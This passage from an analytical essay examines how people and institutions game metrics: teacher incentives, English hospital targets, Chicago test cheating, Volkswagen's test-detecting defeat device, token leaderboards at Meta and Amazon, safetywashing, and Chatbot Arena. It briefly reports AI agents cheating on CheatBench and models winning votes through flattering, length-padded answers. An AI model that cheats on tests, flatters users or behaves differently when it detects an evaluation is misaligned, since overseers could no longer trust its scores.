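The model that predicts lock-in also shows how a group could escape it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust a source less when it represents a larger group, which would keep the product of the weights down as the number of users grows. Fact-checking also helps, as do abilities an AI model gains from something other than human opinion, such as training on problems with checkable answers.

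Even a strong feedback loop can level off before it removes all differences. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates writers and language models that learn from one another. The diversity of the writers' language settled above zero, and it stayed higher when each writer's model learned more from that writer alone. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful about personalisation, which they think replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, since a personal model could preserve the differences between people while strengthening each person's mistakes.

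The evidence from social media is also less alarming than the theory. Studies of echo chambers disagree, and reviews of them have reached no firm conclusion. Milli and colleagues cite research in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and others, who changed the ranking of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards their political opponents between two weeks and three months later.

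That experiment makes a large, rapid effect on individual users unlikely. It could not detect a slower effect through the people who write the posts, because when researchers change only some users' feeds, writers still have an incentive to produce what the ranking promotes to everyone else.

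## How do institutions game a metric?

In a hospital, school or company, the people responsible for a number often know exactly how it works, while people who post on a social network can usually only guess how its ranking works. Staff often also keep the records behind the number and decide how to spend the working day, so they can game a target that their superiors set. A whole organisation can also game a measurement that regulators, customers or investors use to judge it, and whoever controls the definition can change what the number counts.

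### Eight hours and two subjects

Staff can game a target without falsifying records if it covers only some parts of their job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model an employer who can't observe effort directly and can only pay for measured results. The employee has several tasks, or one task with several aspects, that compete for the same time and attention. They illustrate the problem with the American controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests left out.

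*Effort distortion* is a shift of effort from the unmeasured parts of a job to the measured parts. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player who gets a bonus for home runs and may try to hit one when another play would help the team more.

Suppose a teacher has 8 hours to divide between a tested and an untested subject, and pupils learn an amount in each equal to the square root of the hours spent on it. The school's goal is to maximize total learning. An even split gives √4 + √4 = 4. If the school rewards only the test and the teacher responds fully, all 8 hours go to the tested subject. The metric, learning in that subject, rises 41%, from 2 to √8 ≈ 2.83, but total learning falls 29%, from 4 to 2.83, because pupils learn nothing in the untested subject.

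Few teachers would abandon a subject completely. Suppose this one values learning in both subjects equally, and a bonus adds an extra weight b to the tested one. She then chooses the number of hours h that maximises

(1 + b)√h + √(8 − h)

The best choice divides the hours between the tested and untested subjects in the ratio (1 + b)² to 1.

| Extra weight on the test (b) | Hours on the tested subject | Learning, tested | Learning, untested | Total |
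|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 2.53 | 1.26 | 3.79 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 2.68 | 0.89 | 3.58 |
| Only the test counts | 8 | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |

A moderate bonus (b = 1) produces most of the possible rise in the test result and lowers the total by only 5%. The damage grows as the reward for the test increasingly outweighs everything else the teacher cares about, which fits Campbell's view that corruption is a matter of degree.

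The table also assumes that the bonus doesn't make anyone work longer. With b = 1, the total returns to 4 if the teacher works about 53 minutes more. If only the test counts, she would need to work a 16-hour day to reach the same total. A target that distorts effort can therefore still do good if it leads people to work enough extra, but evidence is needed to tell whether it does.

Holmström and Milgrom found that when an important task can't be measured and competes with one that can, a fixed salary may be better than any bonus, because people will usually do some of both tasks without a bonus. In their model, an employer can also put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, then pay only the first by results.

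### Waiting times in English hospitals

In *What's measured is what matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) studied targets in the English health service. In the 2000s, the service published ratings of its hospitals and threatened to dismiss managers whose hospitals missed key targets. Bevan and Hood took three categories of gaming from research on Soviet factories.

A *ratchet effect* arises when this year's result sets next year's target. Thomas and Uminsky repeat the advice that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105%, but never 125%". A factory that produced 125% would gain little that year and face a much harder plan the next. Because superiors judge the director by whether he meets the plan, he games the metric by producing less than he could, so that he meets the plan in more years.

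A *threshold effect* occurs when results cluster just inside a target. Suppose a hospital must see emergency patients within four hours. It cuts the wait for ten patients from 4 hours 10 minutes to 3 hours 55 minutes by making ten others wait three hours instead of one. The hospital meets the target for ten more patients, but the total wait for all twenty rises by 17.5 hours. The target also gives the hospital no reason to hurry once a patient has waited more than four hours.

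*Output distortion* means meeting a target at the expense of something important that nobody measures. Some English hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff into the emergency department. Others made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances.

Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. Hospitals, unlike patients, had a motive to distort their records, so the 21-point gap is a reason to suspect gaming. It doesn't measure how much gaming occurred, because patients may misremember a long wait or count it from a different moment.

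Actual waits also seem to have become shorter. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in Britain, reported that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. The figures come from hospitals' own records, so gaming could account for part of the fall.

Evidence on planned operations is better, because Scotland had a similar health service but did not put its managers under the same pressure. Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared the two countries in *Did “Targets and Terror” Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) and found that long waits fell in England relative to Scotland. In a later study, *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010), they looked for the harm that effort distortion would predict and found little sign that hospitals had neglected less closely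 watched work or discharged patients in worse health. The teacher's example allows for both cancelled operations and shorter waits overall, if the threats got enough extra work out of managers or directed money to a problem they had neglected.

### Teachers who changed the answers

Unlike effort distortion, changing pupils' answers makes their marks an inaccurate record of what they can do in the test. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used years of pupils' answers to each question on a standard multiple-choice test to estimate how often this happened in Chicago's public elementary schools.

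Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that teachers had cheated. The first was an unusual rise in a class's marks followed by an unusually poor year, since pupils would keep what they had learned but lose any gain from answers a teacher had filled in. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers. They searched for identical blocks of answers within a class, because a teacher with little time might fill in the same run on many sheets, and for pupils who missed easy questions but answered hard ones correctly.

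Each sign has innocent explanations. A gifted teacher can produce a sudden rise in scores, and a class that has just studied fractions may give matching answers on fractions. Both signs together are much stronger evidence of cheating. If the signs were independent among honest classes, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of them, or one in 400, would be in the top 5% on both. Jacob and Levitt found many more classes in this group than chance would predict, and estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true rate may be higher because the method misses subtler help, such as giving pupils extra time.

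Cheating also responded to incentives. After Chicago began attaching consequences to low scores in 1996, cheating increased in the classes with the weakest pupils, where the pressure was greatest. The city later let the two economists choose classes for a supervised retest. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected but largely held in the comparison classes, which strongly supports their method.

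An estimate of 4% to 5% means that most classes showed no sign of this kind of cheating, even under pressure. The cheating can still do a lot of damage if a school uses the marks to rank teachers, because classes with doctored marks will be concentrated near the top.

The American bank Wells Fargo made *cross-selling*, or getting existing customers to take more of its products, a target because it saw this as a sign of long-term relationships with customers. Thomas and Uminsky describe how intense pressure on employees led them to open 3.5 million deposit and credit-card accounts without customers' consent. This raised the metric but damaged the relationships it was supposed to represent, since a customer who discovers such an account has good reason to leave the bank. Managers may have contributed through *surrogation*, coming to treat the metric as if it were the goal.

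### Volkswagen's two modes

Wells Fargo's staff gamed a target that their own managers had set, whereas Volkswagen gamed a government emissions test.

Before a car can be sold in the United States, it must pass a laboratory test in which it runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The metric is the pollution in the exhaust during the test, and the goal is clean air where people drive. In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a *defeat device* in about 482,000 diesel cars. A defeat device weakens a car's emission controls outside the test.

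The device was software that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time since the engine started and the air pressure to determine whether the car was undergoing the official test. During the test, the car is on rollers, so the wheels turn but nobody steers. If the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which the car emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on how people drove it.

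The laboratory's instruments were accurate, so repeating the same test would have confirmed the false result. The exploit works like the program that recognises test inputs and prints the expected outputs, except that engineers designed this one. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. According to the agency's notice, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions for more than a year. It admitted to the device only when regulators made clear they would not approve its models for the next year without an explanation.

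Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felony charges in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. In a statement of facts, the company accepted that its engineers had realised they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American standard and would still sell well enough. It also accepted that when parts of some cars' exhaust systems later began to fail, engineers suspected that these cars were running in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra stress on the parts. The engineers then added the steering-wheel signal to make the software better at recognising the test.

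That sequence leaves little doubt that the cheating was intentional. It also shows what the company gained by cheating, since making the exhaust cleaner reduced durability. Customers could notice a broken part but could not see nitrogen oxides, so the company had a reason to sacrifice clean exhaust, which only the official test would check.

### Burning tokens at Meta and Amazon

Technology companies in 2026 wanted employees to work better with AI, but they had no agreed measure of better work, which is harder to define than a clean car or a short wait. Several counted *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. People called the resulting race to use more tokens "tokenmaxxing".

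A Meta employee built a leaderboard, named Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models, that ranked coworkers by how many AI tokens they used. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". The total exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, which would have cost $1.4 million at $5 per million tokens. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their token counts.

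Meta engineers told Gergely, for the software industry newsletter *The Pulse*, that people at the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that anyone could confirm this by reading their prompts. A Microsoft engineer described asking an AI system questions that the documentation already answered and having it build features the engineer planned to discard. The engineer did this for fear of being seen as using too little AI, not to rank high.

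At Salesforce, a small program showed employees their own spending and the minimum the company expected. Many also looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. This is a threshold effect with a moving threshold. If everyone aims 5% above the previous month's average each month, spending rises by about 80% in a year, even if nobody wants to be the top spender.

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *“Tokenmaxxing” spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues used an in-house tool for building agents just to increase their counts. Amazon had told staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed that managers watched it anyway, Roytburg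 (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, one employee admitted to cheating after management said that he or she was not using AI enough. Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* reports that this conversation took place in a performance review.

Both companies distanced themselves from the leaderboards. Claudeonomics came down in April, two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Munis that the employee had removed it "at their discretion" and that the company "did not request this action". According to the notice on the board, it came down because its data had been shared outside Meta. Amazon closed its board, KiroRank, in May. Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees* quotes a spokesperson who called it an informal tracker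 built by a group of employees and said it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake". According to 404 Media, Amazon announced internally that it was closing the board because the board had achieved its aim of encouraging people to use AI tools.

Even if all these statements are true, some of the pressure may have come from management. An unofficial leaderboard can strongly influence employees when management has said it wants more of what the leaderboard counts. Meta's head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and the company had introduced bonuses of 200% or more for its best performers. Amazon's target for weekly use was official.

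Some employees said they gamed the metric deliberately, which is good evidence that it happened. None of these reports establishes how many did it or what share of the 60 trillion tokens they wasted. Estimates of the cost vary widely. Gergely puts Meta's total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and guesses that discounts might reduce it to somewhat more than $100 million. At Munis's price per token, it would be about $300 million.

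One experienced Meta engineer gave Gergely a different explanation. The engineer suspected that the company wanted as much AI use as possible because records of real programming sessions could help train its next coding model. If so, extra use would have served Meta's goal even when it didn't help employees with their work. No other evidence supports this theory, and records of agents doing pointless tasks would presumably make poor training data.

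Companies also had some reason to think that token use was related to productivity. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", but this is one person, chosen because he is the best. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* points out that nobody had published hard figures linking token use to results. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget within four months, and its chief operating officer found no clear connection between the spending and successful products. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber then capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month.

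Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had a token leaderboard as early as 2025. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that it had worked well. Thawar looked into what the heaviest users were building, which would have made pointless use embarrassing. The company also cut off access when someone's spending jumped within a day, and later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. The claim of success is the company's own, and in September 2026 its chief executive was complaining of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more work.

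In October, Amazon published a memo to its engineers that tried to keep measuring AI use without making it a target. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the memo as calling token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, but also as saying that the company's measures of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Amazon asks managers to compare the lightest and heaviest users on their teams and check whether the heaviest produce correspondingly more. If an engineer finds that AI doesn't help, Amazon calls this "a finding, not a failing" and asks the engineer to explain why.

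A number can be informative across a whole company and still mislead when someone uses it to pick out the best people, as in the example of goal and noise. The memo's advice therefore makes sense, because padding should appear among the heaviest users as a high count without much output. But Amazon has not published the correlation, and it will tend to weaken if employees believe that managers still reward a high count.

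### More code, but how much more software?

A company that stops counting tokens may count code instead. Two 2026 studies suggest how that could go wrong, though neither is about employees trying to look busy.

He and colleagues (July 2026) found that the number of *pull requests*, the sets of changes that programmers submit for review, reached 2.09 times its baseline. The share that reviewers accepted and the share later reversed both stayed flat, which is evidence against crude padding. If reviewers used to accept 80 of every 100 requests and had rejected all of the additional 109 as worthless, the acceptance rate would have dropped to 38%. But if programmers had merely divided the same work into smaller requests, the count could have doubled without changing either rate. Reviewers who were short of time might also have accepted requests they would otherwise have rejected.

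MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At 180%, each release involved slightly more than twice as much coding activity as before. Anyone who judged AI by the amount of code would greatly overestimate its effect on what users receive.

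That gap doesn't show gaming either. Before a release, people still have to decide what to build, test it and fix it. If those steps take as long as before, they will hold back releases even when coding is faster. Users also have limited attention, so downloads could stay flat even if the software had improved. Gaming would require pressure to raise the number itself, like the pressure the token leaderboards created. Researchers could test for this by comparing teams whose managers reward code counts with similar teams whose managers do not. If activity rose more in the first group but releases did not, the extra activity would be gaming.

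### Changing what the number counts

An institution can also improve a figure by changing its definition. Some English hospitals did this by counting stretchers in hallways as beds. A hospital can also shorten its recorded waits by starting the clock when a patient comes through the door, which leaves out time spent in the ambulance queue. This is hard to catch by checking the records because every entry may be correct under the hospital's definition.

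Token counts have also changed in meaning while keeping the same name. Google has cited the number of tokens its services process as evidence of growing adoption in its reports to investors. The Decoder's article on Meta calls those figures inflated, because newer models produce large numbers of tokens while they reason. The total can therefore grow a lot even if the number of customers and questions stays the same. Google had a good technical reason to build such models and may not have intended to inflate the count, but the inflation still makes the total a worse measure of adoption.

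Redefining a metric can also repair it. After closing KiroRank, Amazon moved to what it calls "normalised deployments", which the Miami Herald describes as counting AI-assisted code that ships. According to Business Today's *Amazon says using more AI does not make engineers more productive*, the company also looks at "feature velocity", which includes product launches and successful changes to working systems. Both measures are closer to what customers receive than token counts are. Engineers could still game them by shipping many small changes, a possibility that the stable acceptance and reversal rates in He and colleagues' study don't rule out.

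In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They combined each language model's scores on standard capability tests into one capability score, using the single dimension that explained most of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including well-known tests of truthfulness and of knowledge of ethics. Others, such as a test of whether a model behaves ruthlessly in text-based games, did not.

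A company could raise some of its safety scores just by building a stronger model. Suppose that existing models' scores on a safety benchmark equal 20 plus 0.8 times their capability scores. If a new model raises capability from 70 to 80, its safety score should rise from 76 to 84. If it reaches 84, the company has no evidence of safety progress beyond what the capability gain predicts. If it reaches 90, 6 of the 14 points gained need another explanation, which might be better safety training. Ren and colleagues use the term *safetywashing* for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

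This would be redefinition, because "safety" would cover whatever stronger models do better. The correlations show that companies could do this, but not that any company chose its benchmarks for this reason. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark fails to measure safety. A model that gives fewer false answers about medicines is safer for the people who ask, even if it improved only by learning more. Companies may also have worked harder on both capability and safety over time, which would make the two rise together without one causing the other.

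The correlations date from 2024 and depend on the models and tests included. But in CheatBench, a more recent test of conduct, the nine current agents differed widely in how often they cheated, which would be surprising if the benchmark only measured capability. It is therefore harder for a company to get a low cheating rate just by building a stronger model, though it could still train specifically for the test.

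## Was the Chatbot Arena score gamed, and at which levels?

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare language models by voting on their answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and its leaderboard became one of the most closely watched in the industry. The organisation behind it, formerly LMArena, is now called Arena. The clearest case of gaming is Meta's Llama 4 entry of April 2025, which was tuned to please voters and was not the model Meta released. The evidence of gaming at the other three levels is weaker, and Arena disputes much of it.

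### From votes to a score

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. By September 2025 the site had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

A model's plain win rate would depend on which opponents it happened to meet. The Arena score instead comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports. It gives each competitor i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

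P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The score is a logarithm of this strength, on a scale borrowed from chess in which 400 extra points mean ten times the strength. If one model scores 1,250 and another 1,200, the first should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 0.57

A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of battles, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can rank two models even if no battle has paired them. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, then A leads C by 100 and should win about 64% of battles against it.

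The goal the score stands for is less clear. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* describes the mission as "truthful and scientific evaluation of models". But The Decoder quotes LMArena as saying that it is "a positive thing" if testing and data help companies optimise for millions of people's preferences. If the goal is only to please the voters, almost anything that wins honest votes serves it. Most people who consult a leaderboard presumably want to know how useful a model will be to them, and a model can please voters without becoming more useful.

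### Longer and more cheerful answers

Arena's own researchers found that votes depend partly on style. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the answers' length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley–Terry calculation (*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*). They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

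The correction works on the logarithm of the odds of winning. A lead of 50 points adds 0.29 to that logarithm. If a model's answers are usually longer than its rivals', and that length alone adds 0.2, then length explains 35 of the 50 points. The model's controlled lead is the remaining 15 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52%.

Length was the dominant style factor, and formatting had a much smaller effect. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first.

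In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added controls for emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using another language model to classify tone. The coefficient for length was still more than five times that of any other feature, and emojis made almost no difference. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point lead. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. With these controls, xAI's Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

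Neither analysis measured whether models won votes by telling people what they wanted to hear, which is different from using a cheerful tone. The GPT-4o episode makes it plausible that they did.

The link between votes and length is well established, but it is less certain that length itself wins the votes. Li and colleagues point out that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, in which case the correction takes away some credit that the model deserves. The analyses also don't examine how any model was trained. A model trained on human comparisons could learn to write long, friendly answers even if its developers never considered the Arena. At the model level, there is therefore good evidence of what the metric rewards, but only indirect evidence on whether training exploited it.

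Arena later applied the correction selectively. It launched a search leaderboard in August 2025 and soon left style control off by default there, because style affected search votes differently, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

### Meta's entry for Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which the public could not download, did very well on the leaderboard. The Arena then said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect". The Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, added the downloadable version as a separate entry and promised to update its rules.

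This is gaming at the team level, because readers took the score as information about Llama 4, but the model they could get was not the one that had been scored. That is true however good the experimental model was and however much of its score came from style. New votes for the experimental version would not have corrected the problem.

Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had also said that he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he openly criticized the company as he left. His statement is therefore closer to an informed colleague's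 account than a confession, but it agrees with what the Arena had said about its own leaderboard nine months earlier.

### Twenty-seven private variants

The Llama 4 entry also drew attention to how many other versions Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private tests from its published data, so the researchers looked for them with a script that ran 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the questions should not have affected the ranking.

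Twenty-seven of the private models on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Meta's, as did another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten private models and Amazon seven. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their maker, and the researchers could not attribute 14 more to anyone. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that an unnamed provider tested 27 variants before making one public, which ranked second.

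A company that sees all the private scores and releases the best model benefits from best-of-N selection, but Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues simulated the process and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary box in the same version of their paper still gives about 100 points from ten variants. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also objected that the original simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says that this width determined the whole result. The revised paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry calculation instead.

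The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things. LMArena simulated *identical* submissions, so its 11 points are due entirely to luck. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, or 6 points of Arena score, so the best of 50 equal models should score about 14 points too high. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 11 points falls to 5.5 after another 3,000 votes, or to 1 after another 30,000.

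Singh and colleagues let the variants differ in strength, as real ones do. For the best of 20 to score 50 points above the average, the scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, luck would account for only a small part of that spread, so about 47 of the 50 points would remain however many new votes were collected.

LMArena sees such a lasting gain as good. It argues that any non-trivial boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true if the variant voters prefer is also the most useful. But if it won because its answers were longer or more cheerful, new votes from the same public will still put it ahead.

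Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real Arena, with models made by the AI company Cohere. They submitted the same small model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't differ by more than chance. They do overlap, since each extends about 20 points either way, and two copies of one model would typically score about 12 points apart. But the experiment shows that where models have similar scores, a second attempt can gain several places by luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though those intervals also overlap.

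The sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret and whether it favoured large companies. LMArena says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that larger laboratories submit more because they develop more. But it also promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear. Some small laboratories may not have used the option because they didn't know about it.

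LMArena also says it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count six. They say the four on the main leaderboard were part of their own experiment, and that Cohere had never tested privately before. Cohere's total is therefore weak evidence of how evenly companies had used private testing until then.

LMArena's first public answer was that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison objects that this leaves out the main point, that a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. He asked the Arena to publish how many variants a company had tried and how the others scored. If all 27 of Meta's variants had scored well, readers could have concluded that Meta had a strong family of models. If only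 one had, they would have had reason to suspect luck or a good fit to the voters' taste.

### Arena data as training data

Companies can also train on data from the Arena. A company that serves its own model through an API receives every prompt the Arena sends to that model, but a company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) combined. Private testing increases a company's share. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

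LMArena called one of these comparisons misleading, saying that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, not open-weight ones such as Llama. Adding the paper's share for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

They also agree that some models appear much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience.

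This could create a feedback loop. A high rank brings a model more battles, which produce more data, and training on that data may raise its rank further. LMArena confirms that rank affects the number of battles, and under its rules more battles produce more data. It is uncertain whether training on the data raises rank.

To test it, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena battles: 0%, 30% or 70%. They compared the copies with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

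| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's "112%" relative gain. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena, because it uses fixed questions and a language model as judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a correlation across existing models may weaken among models trained on Arena data, which would be a Goodhart effect in the researchers' own metric. An automatic judge can also be biased. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for the preference for long answers in a different benchmark's judge, and that benchmark's correlation with the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. If training on Arena data made the answers longer, a judge with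 the same bias would exaggerate the gain.

Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting. But the scores could also be flat if the model had become better at conversation, since practice at answering people's questions need not improve performance on a multiple-choice test. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by having people judge the three copies on prompts from another source.

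Repeated prompts provide a more direct way to raise a score. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% including near-copies. A company with last month's prompts therefore has a small part of next month's test. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often the most frequent prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes.

The prompts also change over time, and the Arena itself may cause some of the change. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Chinese prompts peaked in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard. Models that are no longer in battles therefore have scores based on older prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with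 four models and a shift from one kind of task to another, removing one model halfway changed the ranking of all four. On the Arena itself, removals affected 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones, which put open models at a small disadvantage.

Overall, the unequal flow of data is well documented, but nobody has shown how much it raised any company's score on the real Arena.

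### What the rank was worth

Companies had strong reasons to want a high rank. Singh and colleagues call the Arena the de facto standard for comparing models and cite articles in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg as signs of its influence. Willison wrote that people were now judging "billions of dollars of investment" by its scores. These are observers' impressions, and neither source links a particular investment to a rank.

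The timing of some releases suggests that companies competed for first place. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that a company was unlikely to take the lead twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. Their argument is plausible, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence for it.

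According to LeCun, after the Llama 4 affair Mark Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined Meta's whole generative AI division. He was reacting to the misleading results, so this doesn't show that Meta had reorganised itself around the score beforehand. Meta's dozens of private variants suggest that it put considerable effort into the Arena, but the public evidence of institutional gaming is much thinner than for the token leaderboards, where employees described what they had done and why.

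The Arena has its own interest in testing unreleased models. It needs companies to supply models and visitors to vote on them, and unreleased models attract both. LMArena has argued that the more of them it tests, the more its community can "impact AI progress". In January 2026, Arena announced that it had raised $150 million from investors, and in recent notices about scoring changes it addresses "our customers" as well as the community. Publishing every failed variant might discourage the companies it depends on.

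The critics had interests too, since several worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had submitted its own models. They disclose this, and say the study began when they noticed their model appeared in fewer battles than proprietary ones. The other critics came from universities and a non-profit institute. These interests are a reason to check how each side chose its figures, but they don't affect the Arena's own statement about Llama 4 or the fact that it let companies test several variants in private.

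### The rules in late 2026

The study ended with five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules as they stood in late October 2026.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's rule in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the provider |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Providers may test several, within Arena's capacity |
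| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quota; Arena may retire a model that is outdated or that cheaper models beat |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Sampling is "typically uniform", with adjustments for integrity and user experience |
| List every removed model | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

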